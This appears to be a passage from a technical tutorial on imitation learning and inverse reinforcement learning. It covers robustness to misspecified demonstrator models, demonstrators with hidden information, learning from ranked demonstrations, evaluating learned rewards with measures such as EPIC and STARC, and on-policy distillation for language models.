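Suppose the learner assumes one model and the demonstrator follows another. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its own model were correct. Skalse and Abate call the learner's model robust to the mismatch if every reward the learner could find this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent by their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by their stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters when the learner has to choose between imperfect policies.

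| Learner's model | Tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | nothing | nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational | any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | some mismatches, with no simple description | a wrong α |

A learner that assumes optimality treats every observed action as a best one, so it builds any mistake into the reward it infers. The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes much better under the weaker standard, because they need not follow its exponential formula. It still fails for a driver who takes the slower road on 60% of trips out of habit, since the learner infers that the driver prefers that road. Skalse and Abate place the causal entropy model between the other two.

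A wrong β or α only rescales the learned reward. If a driver is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers differences in reward that are twice as large as the true ones. The rescaling matters mainly when someone adds the learned reward to another one, such as a hand-written penalty for speeding. Villin and colleagues show that in their setting, the loss from assuming the wrong level of randomness is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch, so a small mismatch does little harm.

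### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Each model also needs a discount factor and the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can make any of the three models learn the wrong reward, except in environments where actions make no difference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the learned reward may not be even approximately right when the error is small, contrary to what they first presumed. The paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount or the dynamics, no bound below 0.5 on this difference can be guaranteed, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated.

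Potential shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.99 but the learner assumes 0.98. For any function Φ of the state, the learner can add 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward without changing the behaviour that its model predicts. Under the true discount factor, the addition that leaves behaviour unchanged is 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so an error of −0.01Φ(s′) remains. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, this error is a penalty of 10 for entering that state, which can outweigh the true rewards if none exceeds 1.

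An incorrect model of the dynamics has a similar effect. If the learner's model gives a gamble even odds, the learner can add 1,000 to the reward for one outcome and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the other without changing the gamble's expected reward. If the true odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the first outcome, these changes overstate the gamble's expected reward by 20.

These are worst cases, and the data give no reason to prefer such extreme rewards. A penalty on large rewards makes them less likely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that rewards transfer approximately between similar dynamics, which is compatible with this result because their analysis limits the size of the reward. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if we know that the true reward belongs to a restricted class. AIRL restricts the reward to a function of the state, which removes much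 of the freedom that shaping gives, but a learner with the wrong discount factor may then find no reward that fits exactly.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be a problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, if a driver takes one of two routes 50.5% of the time and we record 49.5%, we infer the opposite preference. The paper's measure of reward error, which runs from 0 to 1, ignores the size of rewards, so it treats this as a complete reversal. But the driver barely cares which route they take, so acting on the wrong preference does them little harm.

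Experimental evidence is more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors but found that better models reduce them.

### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot learn both a demonstrator's mistakes and their goals from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. We observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

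A driver who never falls off the kart track could want to stay on and steer well, or could want to fall off and always pick the worst action for that goal. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same steering in every state on every track. Recording the driver in several environments therefore can't distinguish them, although it can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping.

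Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference makes the problem worse when each explanation is a pair made up of a reward and a planner. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits contains a full description of the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that seeks immediate reward.

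A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. It also can't distinguish the sensible pair from its reverse, which is longer by only two minus signs.

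Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible explanations are more complex, and they state this as a conjecture. The rest of their argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

Opposite goals can also be natural explanations of the same action. In one poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably lacks the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational under each, given the belief that goes with it.

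### Ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A learner needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them from behaviour alone.

The Boltzmann model already assumes that people tend to choose what they want, because it requires β to be positive. In the two-route example, changing the rewards from 2 and 1 to −2 and −1 and setting β to −1 would predict the same choices, but the assumption rules out this reversed explanation. It seems a safe assumption for someone chosen for doing the task well, and it eliminates the most dangerous mistake. However, we can't use it to tell which of the demonstrator's smaller habits are biases and which are preferences.

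More detailed assumptions can come from psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This approach helps only with the biases the researcher included.

Another option is to learn the behavioural model from cases where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this. Its guarantees for general behaviour require demonstrations from people who err in the same way as the new demonstrator, because these supply information that behaviour alone lacks. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier attempt to learn the model and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

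Other kinds of data can also help. We could ask Alice what she wants, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions. If we could inspect how Alice decides, we could see whether she estimates the odds from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. Doing this for a human brain would require knowing what its internal signals mean.

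### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

A demonstrator can act perfectly and still mislead the learner. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a row of, say, five doors. One opens with a code that the learner can find by trial and error, and has a reward of 1. The other four need no code. One of them, chosen again each time, has a reward of 2, and the other three each have a reward of −2. A demonstrator who knows where the 2 is opens that door at once.

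The demonstrator opens each of the four doors equally often, so a clone without the demonstrator's knowledge learns to pick one at random, for an average reward of −1. The best policy without that knowledge is to enter the code, for a reward of 1, but no demonstration shows this.

Asking for corrections does not help here, because the demonstrator's correct answers depend on something the learner can't see. Situations that look identical to the learner therefore get conflicting labels that no single policy can fit. A version of GAIL whose discriminator sees only the learner's view has the same problem, because opening the four doors at random exactly reproduces the demonstrator's visible behaviour.

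*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured the effect in simulation. In Corners, the agent starts in the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and must reach a particular corner. The demonstrator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, knows which corner it is, while the learner has to search. In TunnelVision, the demonstrator sees all the neighbouring squares and never needs to turn, while the learner sees only three squares ahead and must turn to look for obstacles. In CollectHealth, the agent must collect the right kind of object. The table gives success rates.

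| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning from the learner's view | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Cloning's 24% in Corners is about what guessing one of four corners would give. DAgger helped a lot in CollectHealth, where covariate shift was apparently much of the problem. It hardly helped in TunnelVision, where the demonstrator's answers never show the learner how to look around. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learner the same information as the demonstrator, cloning and DAgger matched or approached the demonstrator's performance, so missing information was the main cause of the failures.

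RAIL (representation-aligned imitation learning) changes the demonstrator. It trains two encoders, one for each agent's view, to give matching outputs for the same situation. To match, the outputs must leave out anything that only one agent can see. The demonstrator then learns the task from its encoded view alone, so it has to search the corners for the target, as the learner does, and the learner can use the same policy. A test network predicted the target corner from the encoded view with 25.4% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

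This approach needs a reward for training the demonstrator and paired views of the same situations. It doesn't work with recordings of people, though we can apply the same idea by letting a human driver see only what the learner's camera sees.

A less drastic option is to limit how much the demonstrator relies on extra information. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses a method based on repeated corrections, in which extra information makes the demonstrator better at the task and at recovering from the learner's mistakes, but makes its actions harder for the learner to reproduce. It proposes a demonstrator that stays as close as possible to the informed one while remaining within a fixed distance of an uninformed one.

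The learner can sometimes work out what it can't see from what has happened so far. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, therefore recommends policies that use the history of the run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) bounds the shortfall. In one special case, the bound includes the term 2δT², where δ reflects how much of the demonstrator's extra information the history does not reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. But a longer history also gives a clone more chances to copy its own previous actions, as in causal confusion.

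Reward inference can also go wrong when demonstrators use information that the data omit. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard methods infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 would assign B a reward log(75/25) ≈ 1.10 higher than A's for every patient, and a policy trained on that reward would give B to everyone.

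The records can't show whether the doctors made mistakes or saw something that nobody wrote down. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing. Their method fits one reward to all the records, then finds the smallest adjustments to that reward for individual patients that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. This does not recover the unrecorded blood pressures, but large adjustments are a reason not to rely on the data.

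### Two drivers and one obstacle

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's definition of imitation learning allows several demonstrators and calls them collectively "the expert". Treating them as one can be dangerous when they disagree. Suppose a barrel stands in the middle of the kart track. One driver always passes it on the left, with a steering value of −0.5, and the other on the right, with +0.5. A clone trained with squared error learns the average of their steering values. With equal numbers of laps from each driver, it steers at 0 and hits the barrel. If 70% of the laps come from the first driver, it steers at −0.2, which may still not be enough to avoid the barrel.

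More laps do not help, nor does DAgger with corrections from both drivers, because their steering still averages to zero as the kart approaches the barrel. Corrections from only one driver would solve the problem if they outweighed the conflicting laps already in the dataset.

The clone can also avoid the barrel if its policy can represent two separate options. If the actions are left, straight and right, and the clone is trained with the log loss, it learns probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50%. It might still alternate between left and right at first, but once the kart is clearly on one side, the only data for that position come from the driver who passes there. Choosing a sequence of several actions at once makes it easier to commit to a side. Another solution is to label each lap with its driver. The learner can then use the label to predict the side, and we can pick the driver to imitate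 at run time.

GAIL also discourages the collision. If we consider only the moment of passing the barrel and assume a perfect discriminator, a learner that always passes on the left has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.22 from the pooled drivers, while one that drives straight at the barrel has the maximum, 0.69. Matching both drivers equally would reduce the divergence to zero.

Reward inference works if the drivers share a goal. A penalty for hitting the barrel explains both drivers' behavior, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can then assign equal probability to passing on each side. But inference can fail if the only feature is the kart's sideways position, because the two drivers' average position is then the middle of the track, the same as that of a kart that hits the barrel.

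If one driver prefers speed and the other comfort, a single reward fitted to their pooled demonstrations will match the average of their preferences, which neither may want. Benac and colleagues cite methods that instead infer several rewards or several types of demonstrator. Someone still has to decide which of these rewards the learner should pursue.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Differences in quality between demonstrations can be useful if the learner knows which ones are better. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, starts from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a reward to each observation so that clips from better demonstrations get higher totals. For each pair of clips, the loss is

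−log [ exp(R_better) / (exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse)) ],

where R is the total predicted reward of a clip. The learner then practises with this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose three demonstrated laps, ranked from worst to best, contain three falls, two falls and one fall. A learner that matches their average aims for two falls. A reward of −1 per fall fits the ranking, and a learner that maximises it will try not to fall at all, even though every demonstration includes a fall.

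Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 ranked demonstrations each, recorded from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 points and T-REX averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

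T-REX therefore needs a ranking and many practice runs in addition to the demonstrations. In the main experiments the ranking came from the true game score, which is not available when nobody can write down a reward. A person can often still say which of two laps was better. Such a ranking is the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is needed. A driver who wants to fall off the track but steers badly would produce the same laps as one who wants to stay on it. A ranking that puts laps with fewer falls first favours the second explanation.

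*Supervised Reward Inference* also describes a way to rank demonstrations automatically, by adding noise to synthetic ones. This assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. However the demonstrations are ranked, the learned reward is most reliable within the range of quality they cover, but the learner has to rely on it beyond that range. If the better laps also happened to be slower, the ranking would fit a preference for slow driving just as well as a preference for good driving.

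## Choosing a method and checking what it produced

A team can usually rule out some methods before training because it lacks something those methods require. The table compares what the five main methods need and produce.

| Method | What the demonstrator supplies | How good and consistent the demonstrator must be | Practice in the environment | Known dynamics | Form of the reward | Output | Main cost |
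|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recorded states and actions | Good enough to copy, with similar choices in similar states | None | No | None | Policy | Recordings that cover enough situations |
| DAgger | Correct actions in states the learner reaches | Able to answer well in unusual states, and in the same way each time | Yes | No | None | Policy | The demonstrator's time |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Recorded trajectories | One goal; costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | None if the dynamics are known | Yes | Usually a weighted sum of features | Reward, and a policy for it | Solving a planning problem after every update |
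| GAIL | Recorded trajectories, often few | Good enough to copy; several styles are acceptable | A lot | No | Any function of state and action, useful only during training | Policy | Practice runs and tuning |
| AIRL | Recorded trajectories | One goal; mistakes follow the maximum causal entropy model | A lot | No | A function of the state alone, if it has to transfer | Reward and policy | Practice runs, plus retraining in the new environment |

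GAIL can work from old recordings, but it needs so much practice in the environment that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis rightly list it as online. Gavenski and Rodrigues class it as offline, meaning that it does not interact with the environment during training. They also group DAgger with adversarial and inverse reinforcement learning, although DAgger uses no reward and needs a demonstrator who stays available during training. Ho and Ermon explain that GAIL explores at random to find out which actions bring it closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, while DAgger can ask the demonstrator what to do. They expect the most efficient methods to combine a model of the environment with access to the demonstrator.

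Fu and colleagues proved that the reward AIRL learns can transfer, but their proof assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and that the training environment's states are linked in a particular way.

### An order of questions

Cloning is a sensible first method to try because it needs only recordings and gives a baseline for the other methods. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that plain cloning gave excellent results on existing benchmarks, but they consider those benchmarks too simple to show how errors compound in real decision problems. The baseline therefore has to be run on the actual task. If cloning isn't good enough there, four questions narrow the choice among the other methods.

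1. Does the demonstrator use information that the learner lacks? None of the five methods solves this problem. It is better to add a sensor or restrict the demonstrator's view before collecting more data.
2. Can the learner practise where mistakes do no harm? A good model of the dynamics counts, because the learner can practise in it. If the answer is no, the remaining option is to improve the clone.
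3. Will the environment change, or does someone need to know what the demonstrator was aiming at? If so, learn a reward. Maximum entropy IRL suits known dynamics and fast planning, and AIRL suits most other cases.
4. If a policy is enough, can the demonstrator answer questions about the learner's states? If so, use DAgger. If not, use GAIL or a related method. Spencer and colleagues show that for a broad class of problems, a simulator can reduce covariate shift without any further queries.

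### Three cases

Suppose a hospital has recorded hundreds of operations and wants a surgical robot to do one part of them, such as suturing. It has no simulator, and the robot can't practise on patients, so the hospital has to use cloning. Inferring a reward would not help much, because the hospital would have nowhere to train a policy with it.

The engineers can still make the clone more robust. If a low-level controller keeps the robot stable, executing several actions at a time limits how far errors grow. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) extends cloning by analysing how the gap between the robot's state and the demonstrated states changes over time, and training the policy to shrink it. Under the paper's stability conditions, this provably makes the clone robust to covariate shift. But if surgeons judge tension by feel and the recordings contain only video, the clone will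 still have to guess the tension. The first real runs should use artificial tissue, with a surgeon ready to take over. The surgeon's interventions then provide examples of recovery that the recordings lack.

The second case is a vehicle in a simulator, with a planner that answers any number of queries. This is close to ideal for DAgger, since crashes do no harm and the planner gives the same answer whether it or the learner is driving. GAIL would need many practice runs to find actions that the planner can supply immediately.

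The main risk is that the planner uses information about cars that the vehicle's sensors can't detect. The developer can check this by restricting the planner to the sensor data and seeing whether the learner then matches it more closely. The developer probably doesn't need to infer a reward, because a planner usually optimises a cost function that is already written down, and the same function can score the learner's runs. If hidden information limits DAgger's performance, the learner can also train on the cost function directly by reinforcement learning, which did better than DAgger in two of the three tasks that Mammadov and colleagues tested.

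The third case is a robot in a warehouse whose shelves will move. A policy might still work if it receives the map as an input and the demonstrations cover many layouts. Otherwise the robot needs a reward that it can use to plan or retrain after each change. If the warehouse has an accurate map and the robot moves predictably, maximum entropy IRL is probably easier to run than AIRL, for the same reasons as in route planning. AIRL becomes more attractive if the robot's movements are hard to model, for example because its loads shift.

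With either method, the reward should depend on features that mean the same thing when the shelves move, such as the distance to the nearest person. A reward tied to floor coordinates could send the robot to where the packing station used to be. Recording the demonstrator in several layouts makes this mistake easier to detect. A state-only reward can penalise sudden braking only if the state includes the recent change in speed.

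### Testing the program on small tasks

A bad result can come from the data, the method or a fault in the program. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, provide small diagnostic tasks to help tell these apart. Each task tests one thing, much as programmers test one function at a time. They ran cloning, both versions of maximum entropy IRL, GAIL, AIRL and a method that learns from preferences between runs on these tasks, with 15 random seeds each.

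| Task | What the learner has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose between a safe route and a shortcut that may end very badly | The 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL did poorly, and the causal version did well |
| EarlyTerm | Prolong runs when each step earns 1, or end them when each step costs 1 | Each GAIL program succeeded at one and failed at the other |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid despite 20 random inputs | Cloning was nearly optimal |
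| Parabola | Follow a curve that changes with every run | Cloning did about as badly as random actions |
| LargestSum | Decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Cloning matched the demonstrator, and most other methods did not |
| InitShift | Start from a place the demonstrator never visited | Every method that learns from demonstrations failed |

EarlyTerm shows the bias caused by the sign of GAIL's reward. Two of the three GAIL implementations matched the demonstrator when longer runs gave more reward, but did worse than random when shorter runs did. The third had the opposite bias. On Parabola, one of the two AIRL implementations came close to the demonstrator and the other did worse than random. A published score for GAIL or AIRL therefore depends partly on which implementation was used.

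In InitShift, the learner moves through a small branching tree. The demonstrator starts at the root and goes right twice, reaching an endpoint with a reward of 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives -1. The demonstrations contain no information about the left branch's endpoints. Methods whose reward depended on the action did worse than random because the demonstrator only went right. The preference method succeeded because it could compare runs from the learner's own starting point. A warehouse robot that starts in an aisle no demonstrator used has the same problem, and tuning the algorithm will not help.

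Freire and colleagues used mostly default settings and did no tuning, so the results are not a ranking of the methods. Each method also received as many demonstration steps as training steps, usually 500,000, so the tasks do not test learning from scarce data. They did not test DAgger. The suite is most useful for finding specific faults before a long training run.

### Running the policy in new conditions

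The basic check on a policy is to run it and count the failures. Average return can hide them. Suppose one policy scores 95 on every run, while another scores 100 on 95% of its runs and crashes on the rest, scoring 0. Both average 95, but the second is too dangerous to drive a car. If a policy completes n independent runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

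Published scores are a weak guide to how a policy will do on a new task. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) found that the lack of standard evaluation makes methods hard to compare. Some popular tests are also very easy to pass. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one sequence of actions and replayed it in 100 new runs. The replays averaged −104.9; anything above −110 counts as solving the task. In Hopper, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the demonstrator's action. This scored 3,530, compared with the demonstrator's 3,536.

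Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, uses mazes whose start, goal and walls can change separately. The learner sees a picture of the whole maze. In the main experiment, it trained on shortest paths through 100 mazes of 5 by 5 squares, always from the lower left corner to the upper right. The table shows how often it reached the goal.

| Test | Cloning | DAgger | GAIL | IUPE, the best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
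| Training mazes | 37% | 57% | 61% | 75% |
| Familiar mazes, new start | 40% | 62% | 68% | 80% |
| Familiar mazes, new start and goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New mazes, validation set | 6% | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| New mazes, test set | 2% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Changing the starting position reduced performance only slightly, but no method reached the goal when the goal was also moved. None of the six methods solved more than 5 of the 100 new test mazes, so the differences between their results on these mazes are too small to rank them.

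The numbers make imitation learning look worse than it is, because cloning had not learned to solve its training mazes. With ten times as much training, it solved all of them and 34% of the test mazes. With a larger image network, it again solved all the training mazes, along with 53% of the test mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues did not try these changes with DAgger and GAIL, so the benchmark does not show which method generalises best. But a policy that solves every training maze and only about half of the new ones has not learned to navigate reliably.

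New test mazes also have to be different enough from the training mazes. In 3 by 3 mazes, cloning solved 53% of the training mazes and 66% of the test mazes. Small mazes often share the same path to the goal, so a learner can succeed by repeating a familiar route.

For the warehouse robot, a good test would change the starting point, the destination and the shelf layout one at a time, then together. If only new destinations cause failures, the demonstrations probably covered too few destinations. If the robot fails whenever the shelves move, it may have memorised routes.

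### Training a fresh policy on the reward

A learned reward can look better than it is because the policy trained alongside it performs well. Researchers can check this by freezing the reward, training a new policy on it from a random start, and judging the result by something other than the learned reward, such as the true reward in a benchmark, or a count of failures or a person's judgement elsewhere. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran this check in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, both with the original wall and after moving it. The table shows average returns under the true reward, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

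| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the rewards it learned did badly even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable along the paths AIRL's policy took but wrong in places an untrained policy visits. Fu and colleagues had found that a state-only reward transferred well in this maze, so implementation details seem to matter a great deal.

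McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied one way a learned reward can fail to train a new policy. They used rewards learned from artificial preferences on a simulated running robot. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but fresh policies trained on the learned reward did worse. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the comparisons were between good runs, while with 1 million they covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues think the reward fitted good behaviour closely and was a poor guide for untrained policies. Demonstrations are usually all good runs too, which is a reason to include the learner's early failures when training a reward.

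In a small grid task, they also found that a single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards in places where it had little data, and new policies went to those places. Averaging five networks removed the problem because their errors partly cancelled. They do not know whether this would work on larger tasks.

The fresh policy should be trained with several random seeds and for different durations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that its repaired rewards produced near-optimal fresh policies in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the fresh policy trained for much longer than the policies used to repair the reward. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as those policies. That may work, but a reward that fails under longer training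 is still flawed, and a stronger algorithm might exploit the flaw sooner.

Repeating the check in a changed environment can reveal errors that don't show up in the original. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is available, the agent behaves perfectly. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option. For the warehouse robot, the change could be as simple as closing the usual loading bay in the simulator.

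We can also collect runs in which the robot stands still, drives in circles or hits a shelf, and check that the learned reward scores them below the demonstrations. It also helps to examine what the reward depends on. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network directly on the true reward for steps taken by a good policy, which is far easier than inferring a reward from behaviour. Even so, in one grid task the network closely matched the true reward on steps like those in its training data but had learned a different rule, which gave the wrong values elsewhere. One of their learned rewards would have encouraged the agent to approach an object that destroys the goal.

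If a new policy trained on the learned reward fails, the cause may be either the reward or the reinforcement learning. Training another policy on a simple hand-written reward in the same environment can distinguish the two. If that policy also fails, the problem is probably in the reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is available, we can compare a learned reward with it directly. Rewards that differ only in scale or potential shaping lead to the same best policy, so subtracting one from the other does not work. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes these differences before measuring the distance.

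EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward R to a standard, or canonical, form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the averages in the brackets by the opposite amount, so the canonical form stays the same.

For example, take two equally likely states, x and y, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for arriving in y and 0 for arriving in x. A second reward adds shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10.

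| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average shaped reward is 5 for steps from x, −5 for steps from y and 0 overall. For the step from x to y, the formula gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The original columns correlate at only 0.71, but their canonical forms are identical.

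The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

The main theorem limits what we can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Suppose a policy is optimal for R₂ but we care about R₁. Compared with the best policy for R₁, it loses at most

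16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K is large if either reward's best policy often takes steps that are rare in the sample. The theorem also covers environments where nobody has trained a policy, as long as the sample covers the relevant steps. However, the bound is very loose. With 16 states, 4 actions and a uniform sample, K can be as large as 1,024. If γ = 0.9 and the reward has size 1, a distance of 0.001 still allows a loss of 164. The theorem shows that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it does not give a useful pass mark.

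In the maze experiment, EPIC identified the bad rewards without training a policy. The distance from the true reward was 0.057 for the reward learned from preferences, 0.404 for AIRL's state-only reward and 0.894 for its state-action reward.

The EPIC distance between two rewards can depend heavily on the sample of steps used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except at a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Yet Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on steps from a good policy and 0.017 on steps from random actions. The distance was 0.397 on steps from a mixture of the two, which sometimes got round the wall and then wandered off. For the warehouse robot, a sample of demonstrations alone would be too narrow.

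EPIC is also weak at comparing learned rewards because it pairs states at random and so evaluates the reward on impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward network was not trained on anything like this, so its output is arbitrary and can distort the distance. Their alternative draws next states from a model of the dynamics, and in two simulated tasks it predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that contain few of the possible steps.

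*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects to EPIC's theorem because its bound ignores the gap between the best and worst policies. A loss of 1 is minor if that gap is 1,000 but serious if it is 1. STARC's family of distances accounts for the gap, and a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. This distance is harder to estimate in large environments. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90, although the true value is 0. The estimate for the reward's opposite was 1.71, so the shaped version was still correctly ranked as closer.

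These newer distances also depend on the dynamics, which favours them if the robot will stay in one known environment. EPIC deliberately ignores the dynamics, so it is more useful when the future layout is unknown, provided that the learned reward gives sensible values for unfamiliar steps.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting a reward more if several others are close to it. This works best when the data come from separate sources. If all the recordings leave out what the surgeon could feel, several methods may learn the same wrong reward.

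## Language models corrected on their own outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake affects everything that follows, much as a steering error changes the kart program's later inputs. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy to language models. The learner writes an answer, and at each position a better model supplies its own probabilities for the next token.

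### Text generation as imitation

In the decision process that Sun and van der Schaar describe, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. The horizon T is the length of the answer in tokens. The demonstrator is usually a stronger language model. Papers in this area call the demonstrator the teacher and the learner the student. The teacher can assign a probability to every possible next token at any point in any text.

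Fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers is behavioural cloning, because at each position the model gets the example answer up to that point, never its own attempt. Language researchers call this teacher forcing, and they call the resulting covariate shift exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to behavioural cloning with a particular loss.

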